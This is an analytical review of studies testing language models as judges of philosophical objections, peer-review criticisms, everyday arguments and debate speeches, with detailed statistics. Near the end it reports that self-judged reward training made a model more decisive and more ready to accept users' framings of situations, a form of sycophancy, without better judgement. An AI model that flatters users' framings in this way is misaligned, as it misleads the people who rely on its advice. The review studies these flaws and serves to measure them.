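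This is good evidence that the trained judge does not depend on particular English wording. It is weaker evidence that the judge follows the arguments, because some superficial features survive rewording and translation. A long objection usually stays long, and one that opens by summarising the position still does so in Mandarin. A more direct check would be to predict the ratings using only each objection's length and whether a model wrote it. If this method were nearly as accurate as the trained judge, the judge's accuracy would be little evidence that it understands philosophy.

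## Which weak objections models overrate

Many philosophers hold that premises about what is the case can never establish a conclusion about what ought to be the case. One position in the LMCA dataset is an attempt to do it anyway:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows from the premises. According to the position, both premises are purely descriptive, since premise 1 is about what someone believes and premise 2 is about whether her beliefs are true.

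The objection that premise 1 already contains an "ought" is wrong, because premise 1 describes Aunt Dahlia's state of mind and could be true even if nobody had any moral obligations. In the same way, "Aunt Dahlia believes that Paris is in Italy" is a claim about Aunt Dahlia, and it can be true even though Paris is in France.

Another objection is that the "ought" is in premise 2. The argument only works if "everything Aunt Dahlia believes" includes her moral beliefs, so premise 2 implies that whenever she believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it, which is a moral claim. Anyone who accepts premise 1 but doubts that Bertie ought to marry Madeline must reject premise 2.

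Three experts gave the objection to premise 1 overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. They gave the objection to premise 2 scores of 0.95, 1 and 1. The two objections begin with almost the same sentence and are about equally clear, and all three experts gave both full marks for centrality, but only the objection to premise 2 is right.

Claude Opus 4 gave the bad objection 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness. In the reasoning that Cooper and colleagues print, the model restates the position correctly and gives the objection full marks for centrality, as the experts did. It then correctly notes that premise 1 describes a belief and that the belief is about an "ought". From this it concludes that premise 1 "smuggles in normative content" and so is not a pure "is" statement. It calls this a well-known fallacy and praises the objection's insight. The conclusion is wrong because a description of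 a moral belief is not a moral claim. The model did not check whether premise 1 could be true if Bertie had no obligation, which would have exposed the error.

Attempts to derive an "ought" from an "is" often hide a moral claim in a premise, so this objection resembles a good one. Opus 4 may have recognised the pattern without checking whether it applied, though one transcript can't establish that. The example was one of the model's largest errors on the dataset, so it doesn't show how often models overrate weak objections.

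### How far an untrained model overrates weak objections

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* gives figures for one model, Qwen 3.6-27B. One of the study's test sets contained 100 objections that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The researchers compared the model's ratings of these objections before and after they trained it on other expert ratings:

| Author of the weak objection | Number | Mean score, untrained | Scored 0.9 or more, untrained | Scored 0.9 or more, trained |
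|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

Untrained Qwen was about three times as likely to give a weak objection a top score if a model had written it. The counts are small, since it gave top scores to about 17 of the 58 weak objections written by models and about 4 of the 42 others.

Untrained Qwen overrated weak objections whoever wrote them, and the averages suggest that authorship accounts for the smaller part of the overrating. It gave weak human-written objections an average of 0.62, at least half a point more than the expert gave them. Weak model-written objections averaged only a tenth of a point higher.

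Generous marking may explain some of this overrating, but it does not affect the ranking error. Qwen's ranking error shows that it also put pairs of objections in the wrong order.

### What training changed

The researchers trained Qwen with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps a model's original weights fixed and learns a small set of additional ones. Qwen's rating was the weighted average of the digits from 0 to 9, as in the comparison without written reasoning.

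The researchers trained the model to match a bell curve over the ten digits, centred on the expert's rating. This penalises probability on a distant digit much more than probability on a neighbouring one, and it reflects the uncertainty in the expert's own ratings. The simplest target would have been to match only the probability-weighted average of the digits to the expert's rating. But a model could then match a middling rating by putting half its probability on the lowest digit and half on the highest, which would mean the objection was either worthless or perfect when the expert thought it was neither.

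The method needs only scores, whereas training a model to reason in writing would have required experts to write out good reasoning for each objection, which takes much longer than rating it. The training sets were small. The only one with a reported size had 343 objections.

Training lowered Qwen's ranking error on unseen objections, often to the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers had asked to reason in writing three times per objection. In the data split they examined most closely, the usual three training passes cut Qwen's error by 31% in English but only 15% in Mandarin. Twelve passes roughly halved it in both languages.

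The lower ranking error shows that the trained model got better at telling objections apart, and didn't just mark them more strictly. Subtracting 0.3 from every score would also have kept all weak objections below 0.9, but it would have left every pair in the same order and the ranking error unchanged. The zeros in the last column of the table are therefore weak evidence by themselves.

It might have done so without getting better at philosophy. Suppose the untrained model gives a strong human-written objection 0.7 and a weak model-written one 0.8. Subtracting 0.2 from every objection that reads as if a model wrote it would put the two in the right order. Since models wrote most of the weak objections in LMCA, this crude rule would often help.

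The rule would make sense as a correction if the untrained model gave higher ratings to fluent, confident writing. The gap between 29% and 10% fits that explanation, but rewording an objection hardly changed Qwen's rating, even before training. If polish raised ratings, rewriting the plainer human objections should have raised theirs, assuming the rewriting made them more polished. The model may still have given higher ratings for features that survive rewording, such as a confident tone.

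The gap may also come from how Cooper and colleagues chose the model-written objections. They favoured ones that had divided or fooled their best model judges, so a bad objection that every judge recognised as bad was less likely to be included. They did not filter the human-written objections this way. Qwen could therefore overrate weak model-written objections more often than weak human-written ones even if it had no preference for how models write. The researchers who trained Qwen think this effect is fairly weak, because nobody chose the objections to fool Qwen in particular.

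Selection can explain why the untrained model did worse on model-written objections, but not why training helped with unseen ones. The most optimistic explanation is that Qwen could already follow many of the arguments and the expert ratings taught it to apply that ability. This is plausible, since a few hundred examples are too few to teach a model philosophy from scratch. But they could easily teach it a shallow rule, such as marking down model prose. The results on reworded and translated objections favour real understanding, as does the fact that the trained model also stopped giving top scores to weak human-written objections. A sharper test would be the ranking error on pairs in which humans wrote both objections, because that rule could not help there.

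### How models weigh reviewers' criticisms

A peer reviewer's objection to a scientific paper can be mistaken, correct but minor, or serious enough to justify rejecting the paper. Experts can often tell which by checking the paper.

An early test by Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers*, is now mainly of historical interest. Forty researchers in natural language processing looked for deficient sentences in reviews, meaning ones that were factually wrong, unsupported, unconstructive or overly emotional. They judged about 6% of the sentences in 380 human-written reviews to be deficient. The best model, the Claude Opus of the time, found 42% of these, but only 17% of the sentences it flagged were among them.

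A year later, in *CLAIMCHECK*, Ou, Walden and colleagues (2025) asked experts to rate how well founded reviewers' criticisms of rejected machine-learning papers were. In a pilot on five reviews, the experts hardly agreed on these ratings, with a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.2. On the main dataset, the best model, OpenAI's o1, reached 0.27 against a single expert. The expert ratings are too noisy to show whether models overrate bad criticisms.

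Ou and colleagues also asked four models which of a paper's claims a given criticism disputed, and all four agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another. A model that misidentifies the disputed claim will have trouble judging how central that claim is to the paper.

The most informative study, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), is much larger. In it, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers, and the rest came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether a correct one was significant, and finally whether it came with enough evidence.

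Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms, and three newer models rated the same ones with access to the papers, figures and code. The models seemed to do about as well as a second scientist. On correctness, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the first scientist 87.9% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the second scientist.

These percentages overstate skill at judging because most of the criticisms were correct. The two scientists agreed about the correctness of 779 criticisms, accepting 743 and rejecting 36. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 accepted 13 of the 36 incorrect criticisms and rejected 41 of the 743 correct ones. That makes 54 errors, whereas a judge that accepted everything would have made 36.

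GPT-5.4 accepted more than a third of the bad criticisms and rejected about one in eighteen of the good ones. Its wrongful rejections still outnumbered its wrongful acceptances by three to one, because good criticisms were much more common.

Like the objection to Aunt Dahlia's first belief, the 13 bad criticisms that GPT-5.4 accepted are specific and sound expert. One paper used data on the relative amounts of different things to estimate how their absolute amounts vary together. The critic called this mathematically impossible because of "the identifiability problem inherent in compositional data". The problem is real, since you can't work out a total from shares of it alone. But both scientists rejected the criticism because the paper's method corrected for this problem. GPT-5.4 accepted the criticism without checking for that correction.

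GPT-5.4 made a different mistake with the 41 good criticisms it rejected. It would find something in the paper that partly answered the criticism and treat it as a full answer. One reviewer complained that a paper had no ablation study, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. GPT-5.4 called this incorrect because the paper compared two versions of its system. Both scientists sided with the reviewer because that comparison did not isolate the contribution of each kind of information the system used.

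Models wrote 37% of the full set of criticisms but 10 of the 13 bad ones that GPT-5.4 accepted. Humans wrote the other 63% and 29 of the 41 good ones that it rejected (71%). Kim and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.4 holds human criticisms to a stricter standard and gives models credit for technical detail. The second claim is better supported than the first, because chance could easily produce the difference between 63% and 71%. The 10 of 13 would also be weaker evidence if models wrote most of the 36 bad criticisms.

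Still, the examples fit the conclusion. A human reviewer complained that several figures "are not referred to in the main text." GPT-5.4 rejected the complaint because the text technically cited all of them. Both scientists accepted it, taking the reviewer to mean that the paper never properly discussed the figures.

GPT-5.4 misjudged the significance of 56 valid criticisms, and it more often understated serious points than overstated minor ones.

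The three models agreed with each other on the significance of 85% to 89% of the criticisms, but with either scientist on only 54% to 65%. The models all had the same detailed instructions about what counts as significant, which may explain part of the difference. If models also make the same mistakes about philosophy, Qwen would probably overrate the same weak objections as the judges Cooper and colleagues used. The way LMCA's objections were selected would then explain more of Qwen's trouble with model-written objections than the researchers who trained Qwen suppose.

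This study also shows why marking down model prose would be a bad general rule. The scientists rated 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well evidenced, compared with 48% of those from the best human reviewer of each paper. A judge that had only learned to distrust model prose would do badly on GPT-5.2's criticisms, so they would be a good test for the trained Qwen model.

### When models weigh their own criticisms

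Models inflate minor points more clearly when they write the reviews themselves. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study left 260 comments on specific weaknesses of the model-written reviews. In 54 of these, they complained that the model had ignored the field's norms, and in another 46 that its demands were too harsh or outside the paper's scope. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. A specialist replied that this was true but irrelevant, since researchers at CERN keep such material within the collaboration and release it only in exceptional cases.

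In *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, Jin (2026) measured this kind of inflation. Jin ran four reviewing systems, in six combinations of system and model, on 48 AI safety papers that conferences had accepted or rejected. Jin judged the systems' criticisms against the written decision of the area chair, the senior researcher who rules on a paper after the reviewers have commented and the authors have replied. Jin assumes that no criticism of an accepted paper was decisive, since the area chair accepted the paper despite it.

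Five of the six combinations presented 25% to 55% of their criticisms of accepted papers as decisive. One system running on Claude Opus did so for 49% of its criticisms of accepted papers and 52% of its criticisms of rejected ones, so the quality of the paper made almost no difference. The sixth combination presented only 10% as decisive, partly because it listed many minor points. Among its three most severe criticisms of each paper, the rate was 28%.

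In one case, a human reviewer noted that a paper's main metric lacked formal validation, a moderate problem that the authors later resolved. The Claude Opus system turned this into the claim that the metric does not measure what it is supposed to, and treated it as a fatal flaw. It presented a real gap in the evidence as proof that the metric was wrong, which confuses undercutting a claim with rebutting it.

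The exact percentages are uncertain. Most of the systems do not label the severity of their criticisms, so Jin used a language model to infer it from the wording, and blunt writing may have counted as severity. Area chairs also sometimes accept papers with serious flaws. The Claude Opus system was somewhat selective. On rejected papers, it found 68% of the decisive criticisms, compared with 48% of those the authors had resolved.

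The studies also differ in what they count as important. Kim and colleagues told their model judges that a criticism is significant if acting on it would genuinely improve the paper. *PRISM* (2026), another benchmark of model reviewers, reserves its "critical" label for flaws that require new experiments, revised proofs or changes to the core claims. Jin counts a criticism as decisive if it led to rejection. A judge could be well calibrated on one of these scales and far too harsh on another, so comparing the rates across studies is unsafe.

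A model that overrates its own criticisms may not necessarily overrate other people's. Reviewing systems are told to find faults, and some of those Jin tested have to list reasons for rejection even if there are no good ones. GPT-5.4 was not asked to find faults when it judged existing criticisms, and it erred more often towards dismissing them.

### Evidence on each kind of weak objection

The LMCA rubric warns raters about several kinds of weak objection:

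| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Generic complaint | The position ignores the complexities of the issue (without naming any). |
| Bare disagreement | The position is that 10% of people isn't many, and the critic replies that it is a lot. |
| Appeal to authority | Most philosophers reject the view. |
| Point the author already allows for | The policy could have other downsides (without naming any). |
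| Attack on a stronger claim than the author made | The position is that a voting system resists tactical voting better than its rival, and the critic replies that it elects more extremists. |

In the last example, the critic answers a claim the author never made, that the voting system is better overall. The rubric gives such an objection a centrality of 0. Whether these kinds of objections are weak also depends on context. Pointing out that a policy could have downsides is worthless against someone who merely recommends the policy, but it is a fair reply to someone who thinks any policy with a certain advantage is worth adopting.

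The best-documented errors fall outside these kinds. The objection to premise 1 of the Aunt Dahlia argument and the one about compositional data are both specific, central and on topic, but they are wrong, and a judge has to work through the argument or check the paper to notice the error. The rubric's ordinary scores for strength and correctness cover such objections.

Earlier evidence suggested that models overrate generic complaints, but newer evidence suggests the opposite. Du and colleagues found that superficial criticism was among the hardest kinds of deficiency for 2024 models to spot. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was, if anything, too hard on vagueness, and rejected some loosely worded human criticisms that both scientists accepted. Models still write generic complaints themselves. When Ou and colleagues asked models to find weaknesses in specific claims, the results were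 often too general to be useful.

There is some evidence that models miss attacks on claims the author never made. In 2024, models were also worse at spotting reviewers' remarks about things a paper had not said than at spotting most other deficiencies in reviews. Nobody in these studies repeated the test with newer models.

Whether models overrate objections that a paper has already answered depends on the model's role. The reviewing systems that Jin tested escalated criticisms that the authors had resolved in the version under review, at rates from 34% to 70%. But when GPT-5.4 judged other people's criticisms, it was too quick to decide that the paper had already answered them.

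None of these studies has separate figures for bare disagreement or appeals to authority. Labels and explanations can change a model's verdict on a text, so models might also give too much credit to an objection that cites experts. As a first check, someone could sort the 100 weak objections from the Qwen test by kind and compare the model's existing scores.

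## Ranking short arguments on everyday controversies

Researchers can ask members of the public to rate short arguments about everyday controversies, such as whether to ban abortion or single-use plastics. These ratings are much cheaper to collect than ratings of philosophical objections and peer reviews, which need experts. Most of the scores measure persuasiveness, although the label in the dataset is often "quality" or "strength".

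*Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an early study, used a collection of debates with votes and information about the voters to test language models on three tasks: telling strong arguments from weak ones, predicting a person's stance from their beliefs and demographics, and predicting whether an argument would appeal to that person. The models did about as well as people, and combining several models' predictions did better.

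### What the scores mean

IBM-ArgQ-30k is a corpus of arguments one or two sentences long. Crowd workers rated each argument positive or negative, and its score is the weighted share of positive ratings, from 0 to 1. The score measures how many people approve of an argument, not how strongly they approve. An argument that everyone finds passable scores 1, while one that six in ten find brilliant and the rest reject scores about 0.6.

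Dagstuhl-15512 is a small corpus that three experts scored on fifteen dimensions for Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues. Unlike most crowd workers, the experts knew argumentation theory.

Gienapp, Stein and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality*, built a third corpus, Webis-ArgQuality-20, from 1,271 debate-website texts on 20 topics. They showed pairs of texts to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and asked one question for each of the three main dimensions of quality:

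| Dimension | Question for the crowd |
|---|---|
| Logical | Which text has the better logical structure? |
| Rhetorical | Which text has the better style of speech? |
| Dialectical | Which text would be more useful in a debate? |

These questions are simpler than the definitions they stand for. An argument can have a clear logical structure and premises that nobody should believe.

The workers also seem to have been fast. They earned 8 cents for five comparisons, which Gienapp and colleagues say came to at least $8 an hour. At that rate, five comparisons took at most 36 seconds, or about 7 seconds per pair. Since 869 of the 1,271 texts are over 100 words long, most workers can't have read both texts properly.

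This may be why the crowd's scores correlate so strongly with word count, at 0.63 to 0.65 depending on the dimension. Gienapp and colleagues considered whether workers voted for longer texts without reading them. They thought it more likely that very short texts deserved their low scores, because the correlation falls to between 0.28 and 0.37 among texts of more than 100 words. Both explanations could be partly right.

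### From pairwise choices to a ranking

A Bradley–Terry model gives every argument a positive number, γ, and assumes that the chance of argument i beating argument j is

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

Suppose people compare three arguments for school uniforms. Argument A beats B in 8 of 12 comparisons, B beats C in 9 of 12, and nobody compares A with C. Only the ratios between the γ values matter, so we can set C's γ to 1. B's γ is then 3, because 3 / (3 + 1) is 75%, and A's is 6, because 6 / (6 + 3) is 67%. The model ranks A first, B second and C third, and predicts that A would beat C in 6 of 7 comparisons.

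Because the model can fill in missing comparisons like this, researchers don't need to have people judge every pair. Gienapp and colleagues tested how many judgements they could leave out, using an older dataset in which five people had judged every pair of 32 arguments on each of 20 topics. The model's ranking from 368 of the 2,480 judgements per topic still correlated at 0.92 with the ranking from all of them.

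Now suppose people do compare A with C, and C wins 7 times out of 12. They prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no three numbers can reproduce that. The model uses the numbers that make the observed choices most probable, which are also the numbers that make each argument's expected number of wins equal its actual number. A and B have each won 13 of their 24 comparisons and C has won 10, so A and B both get 1.4 and C gets 1, even though A beat B two times out of three.

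A Bradley–Terry ranking assumes that arguments lie on a single scale, and the method will produce a ranking even if they don't. People could prefer argument A to B, B to C, and C to A if they notice different things in different pairs, such as a good statistic in one and a spelling mistake in another.

The basic formula also doesn't account for ties, and it gives an infinite score to any argument that wins every comparison. Gienapp and colleagues added a term for ties. They also added an imaginary argument that wins once and loses once against each real one, which keeps every score finite.

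### Twelve models against the crowd

*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (May 2026) tested whether 12 open-weight models could reproduce the rankings in Webis-ArgQuality-20. Those rankings are based on choices by Mechanical Turk workers, not experts, with one worker judging each pair on each dimension. The models were given the same pairs and had to choose which argument was logically, rhetorically or dialectically stronger, or call a tie.

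The best was Llama 3.3 70B, with three worked examples in its prompt. These figures are averages over the three dimensions:

| Judge | Same choice as the crowd worker | Reported kappa | Kendall's tau with the crowd's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.9% | 0.493 | 0.33 |
| Always choosing argument A | 46.9% | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Random choice | 35.8% | 0.286 | −0.01 |

The study calls the kappa of 0.493 moderate, but something is wrong with the scale. Random choices and a judge that always gives the same answer should both have a kappa of about 0, yet here they score 0.286 and 0.43, respectively.

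The crowd chose A about 47% of the time, B about 40%, and a tie in the remaining 13%. If Llama gave the three answers in similar proportions, it would agree with the crowd about 40% of the time by chance. Correcting the raw agreement of 53% for chance would then give a kappa of (0.53 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or roughly 0.2.

The correlations don't have this problem. Llama's ranking had a Pearson correlation of 0.473 with the crowd's and a Spearman rank correlation of 0.477. Its Kendall's tau was 0.327, so it put about one pair in three in the opposite order from the crowd. This agreement is clearly better than chance, but lower than one would expect if the model judged well and the crowd's ranking were a good standard.

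Word count predicts the crowd's scores better than any of the models does, correlating with them at about 0.64, compared with 0.47 for Llama. The two studies handled ties differently when they computed the scores, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Because the workers spent only seven seconds on a pair, a model's disagreement with them is weak evidence that it judges arguments poorly.

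The models did agree with one another. Qwen2.5-72B's ranking correlated at 0.83 with Llama's but only 0.46 with the crowd's. As in Kim and colleagues' study of reviewers' criticisms, the models seem to share a standard that people don't. Noise in the crowd's choices must also explain part of the gap, since no judge can predict it.

#### No difference between the dimensions

Llama did about equally well on all three dimensions. Its correlations with the crowd were 0.474 for logic, 0.476 for rhetoric and 0.469 for dialectic. This could mean that models judge logic as well as they judge style.

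A less flattering explanation is that neither the crowd nor the models judged the three dimensions separately. The crowd's scores on them correlate at 0.55 to 0.63, and Gienapp and colleagues found that a single underlying factor, to which all three contribute about equally, accounts for 73% of the variation. They interpret this factor as overall quality, but it could also include length or effort. The models' basic instructions for the three dimensions differed by one adverb and did not tell the models to ignore the other two. A model that judged logic by how confident a text sounded could have got the same results.

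#### Size, reasoning and consistency

In most families, the larger models did better than the smaller ones, but asking a model to reason through the sub-dimensions before answering did not reliably help. Consistency did not indicate quality either. Without worked examples, Mistral-7B gave the same verdict on each pair in all three runs, yet it matched the crowd only 27% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Olmo2-7B and Mistral-22B chose the second argument too often, and their rankings were almost unrelated to the crowd's.

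All 12 models were well behind the frontier by May 2026, so the study says little about what the best models can do.

### Quality tasks in ArgBench

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of judgement. It converts 33 existing datasets into 46 tasks, nine of which concern argument quality. In one of these, a model rates Dagstuhl texts as low, medium or high, and in another it picks the better of two arguments from IBM-ArgQ-30k. In others, it judges how reasonable or controversial an argument is, or whether a claim needs revising.

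The benchmark scores these tasks with macro F1. Each possible answer gets an F1 score, which combines how often the model is right when it gives that answer with how often it gives that answer when it should. Macro F1 is the plain average of these scores, so rare answers count as much as common ones, and a perfect score is 1.

Two versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, scored between 0.37 and 0.40 on the quality tasks. Worked examples helped slightly, and the larger version was hardly better than the smaller one. Five of the nine tasks have two possible answers, three have three and one has six, so guessing would average about 0.41 if the answers were evenly balanced. The answers probably aren't balanced, which would lower the score for guessing, but the two models can't have done much better than guessing.

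Both models scored even lower, between 0.23 and 0.29, on tasks about patterns of reasoning, such as naming a fallacy. One of those tasks has 13 possible answers, and another requires the model to mark the exact words that contain the fallacy, so the lower scores don't show that reasoning is the harder skill.

### A judge that matches the experts

A newer study, *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), has more encouraging results. The researchers needed a judge of arguments to train another model, so they first compared the judgments of two candidates with people's. Both are Google Gemma 4 models, called 4B and 31B after their approximate size in billions of parameters.

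Each judge compared 15,000 pairs from IBM-ArgQ-30k in both orders, and the researchers counted ties and inconsistent verdicts as abstentions.

| | 4B judge | 31B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 33.5% | 10.7% |
| Agreed with the crowd, when it gave a verdict | 78.5% | 80.4% |
| The same, for crowd scores at most 0.25 apart | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| The same, for crowd scores more than 0.75 apart | 93.3% | 95.0% |

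Over all 15,000 pairs, the 4B judge gave a consistent verdict that matched the crowd on about 52%, and the 31B judge on about 72%. When abstentions are excluded, the two judges matched the crowd almost equally often. The judges seldom declared a tie, and nearly all the abstentions occurred because a judge's verdict changed when the order of the two arguments was swapped.

Both judges did little better than chance when the crowd's scores were close. This may not reflect poor judgment, because a small difference in approval can depend on which people happened to rate the argument. The high figures for large differences are less impressive than they look, because when nearly everyone approves of one argument and rejects the other, the rejected one probably has an obvious defect.

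The researchers also tested the 31B judge on Dagstuhl-15512. Its Kendall correlations with the three experts were 0.47, 0.45 and 0.45, while the experts' correlations with one another ranged from 0.43 to 0.55. On each of the fifteen dimensions, too, the judge's agreement with every expert was at least as high as the lowest agreement between any two experts. By this measure, the judge agreed with the experts about as well as a fourth expert might, though the experts often disagreed with one another.

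#### Logic and rhetoric

The 4B judge abstained most often on logic and least often on rhetoric, while the 31B judge did the opposite. This might suggest, but does not show, that small models can judge style and that larger ones learn to judge reasoning.

The accuracy figures don't support that. For both judges, the dimension with the most abstentions also had the highest agreement with the crowd on the remaining pairs. A judge that abstains on hard pairs is left with easier ones, so its accuracy rises even if its judgement is no better. IBM-ArgQ-30k also has only one score per argument, so it can't show whether a verdict about logic was correct.

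The 31B judge's overall verdicts matched its verdicts on logic more often than those on rhetoric, while the opposite was true of the 4B judge. When the 31B judge gave a clear overall verdict, its verdict on logic was the same 98.6% of the time and its verdict on rhetoric 88.7% of the time. For the 4B judge, the figures were 82.4% for logic and 93.7% for rhetoric. But each judge contradicted itself on at most 1.2% of these pairs, preferring one argument overall and consistently preferring the other on a particular dimension. As with the crowd, the judges' verdicts on every question seem to reflect a single opinion of each argument.

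### How much people disagree

Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) note that even experts are often inconsistent when they assess argument quality, and crowds disagree more about persuasiveness. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026), 288 people each read ten pairs of model-written arguments for banning single-use plastics and chose the better argument in each pair. Two people who had read the same pair agreed only 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.118).

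This limits how often any judge can agree with individuals. Suppose every pair splits people 67 to 33. Two people picked at random would then agree 56% of the time (0.67² + 0.33²), and a judge that always chose the more popular argument would agree with a random person 67% of the time. If the splits varied between pairs but two people still agreed 56% of the time on average, the judge's limit would be below 67%.

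A judge can match the majority's preference much more often than an individual's, because averaging removes individual quirks. GPT-5-mini chose the majority's favourite in 36 of 50 pairs, or 72%. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 84%.

Bamberger and colleagues also used a test that leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model or that person agrees better with everyone else. The model did at least as well as the person 84% of the time. The average person is a poor predictor of the others on this task, so this result does not show superhuman judgement. It does support using GPT-5-mini as a cheap substitute for a survey on this topic, which is what the researchers wanted it for.

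The meaning of a high score also depends on why people disagree. If they read carefully but have different tastes, their average is a fair measure of what persuades that audience. If they skim, the average reflects whatever skimmers notice, such as length. A judge could match either average without being able to tell whether the premises support the conclusion. In *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models*, Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues name the many notions of quality and the subjectivity of people's perceptions as the field's main hurdles.

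A low score is ambiguous too. Only one worker judged each pair in Webis-ArgQuality-20, so nobody knows how often a second worker would have agreed. Llama's 53% could be close to the ceiling or far below it. The 67% ceiling from Bamberger and colleagues doesn't apply here, because their arguments all came from one model and were probably more alike.

### Training a model on its own verdicts

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used the 4B model as both writer and judge. They hoped that rewarding good arguments would make it better at moral judgement. The training worked as follows:

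1. The researchers collected 156 moral dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Moby-Dick*. A logic program checked that no action could satisfy both of the duties in conflict.
2. The model wrote eight answers to each dilemma from the perspective of an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism.
3. The same model compared all 28 pairs of answers in both orders. Contradictory verdicts counted as ties.
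4. A version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties turned the verdicts into a score for each answer, minus a penalty if the answer was longer than the others in its group.
5. Training made answers more likely if they scored above the average of the other seven, and less likely if they scored below it.

The model judged its own work throughout, so its standards could change along with its writing.

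The model learned to write more decisively. "Must" and "should" became much more common, and "because" and "though" became rarer. Words like "must" had the strongest association with reward of all the style features the researchers measured. The style changed in much the same way under all five ethical theories, so the model had not adopted one of them. The average answer also grew from 780 to 1,078 words despite the length penalty. The penalty compared answers only within a group, so it couldn't stop them all from getting longer together.

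The researchers then tested the model on questions unlike the ones in training:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect or hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Accepts the framing in a user's request for advice | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, in both versions of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
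| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and more consistent, but its judgement did not improve. It also accepted the user's description of the situation more often, which made it easier to sway in that respect. Its tendency to side with the narrator, a form of sycophancy, hardly changed.

The model accepted framings more often after training, but the size of the increase is hard to determine because the two judges' scores differ so much. The model scored its own replies on this measure, and counted 5.2% of those from before training as accepting the framing. The 31B judge counted 54.3%. Its scores also showed an increase after training, of 4.3 percentage points.

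De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will look for premises that lead to one, and that the easiest to find are those in the user's message. The training did not penalise false premises. As further evidence, they gave the untrained model four examples of decisive answers. Reordering the options then changed its verdict only 2.1% of the time, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of replies. However, with four arbitrary examples it accepted the framing in 81.4% of replies, so examples may increase acceptance for reasons unrelated to decisiveness.

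Each set-up had only one training run, and no person rated the trained model's arguments. Two variants of the training also made the model more consistent without improving its moral judgement, so the main result is probably not a fluke. The result may still depend on the model's size, or on the model acting as its own judge, since no run used a separate judge.

Training also made the model a less reliable judge. On the IBM-ArgQ-30k pairs, its verdict changed with the order of the arguments 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9%, even though it had become steadier when choosing between options in a dilemma. This decline did not show up in its agreement with the crowd, which was 82.4% before training and 82.2% after on the pairs where it reached a verdict both times.

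## Scoring debate speeches and networks of arguments

A debate speech is harder to score than a short argument because it contains several points that have to fit together. IBM researchers collected ratings of hundreds of speeches while building Project Debater, a system that debates people. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) used 631 of these speeches to test 23 language models as judges.

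The speeches average about 600 words, and each argues for a proposal, such as making more use of genetic engineering. Fifteen experienced annotators scored every speech from 1 to 5 by how strongly they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side. This single score covers the strength and relevance of the arguments, the style, and the accuracy of the facts.

The researchers tested whether a model could stand in for a person. They took pairs of annotators who had both rated at least 50 of the same speeches and measured how well the two agreed. They then replaced each member of the pair in turn with the model and measured how well it agreed with the remaining annotator. They used a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

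Some models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, and Qwen2.5-72B did slightly better. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did badly. Above that size, general ability predicted performance poorly, since the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen beat GPT-4o, a much stronger model generally.

Most pairs of annotators had scored few of the same speeches, so these figures are noisy. For a more reliable check, the researchers computed Kendall's tau between each model's scores and the average of all fifteen annotators, over all the speeches. Larger models usually did better, but o3, one of OpenAI's best reasoning models at the time, did worse than several simpler ones. Asking for a sentence or two of justification before the score helped most of the larger models slightly.

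### Good rankings on a different scale

The two measures sometimes ranked judges differently. Llama 3.1 8B had a higher kappa than the 70B version but a lower tau. Suppose people give three speeches average scores of 4, 3.5 and 3. One judge gives them 4, 2 and 1, which puts them in the right order but scores the last two much too low. Another gives them 4, 3 and 4, which is closer to people's scores but puts the worst speech level with the best. Tau is higher for the first kind of judge, while kappa tends to be higher for the second.

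The strong judges resembled the first kind. Qwen2.5-72B gave speeches by expert human debaters about 4 on average, as people did. But it gave speeches by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, only about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. The gap between the two groups was therefore roughly half a point in people's scores and two and a half points in the model's. Adding a constant to the model's scores would not fix this, because they were too low only for some speeches.

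Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that strong judges may be more decisive, or that averaging fifteen people's scores smooths out the extremes. Averaging narrows the spread of scores for individual speeches, but it can't change the average for a group of speeches, so it doesn't explain the harshness towards GPT-2.

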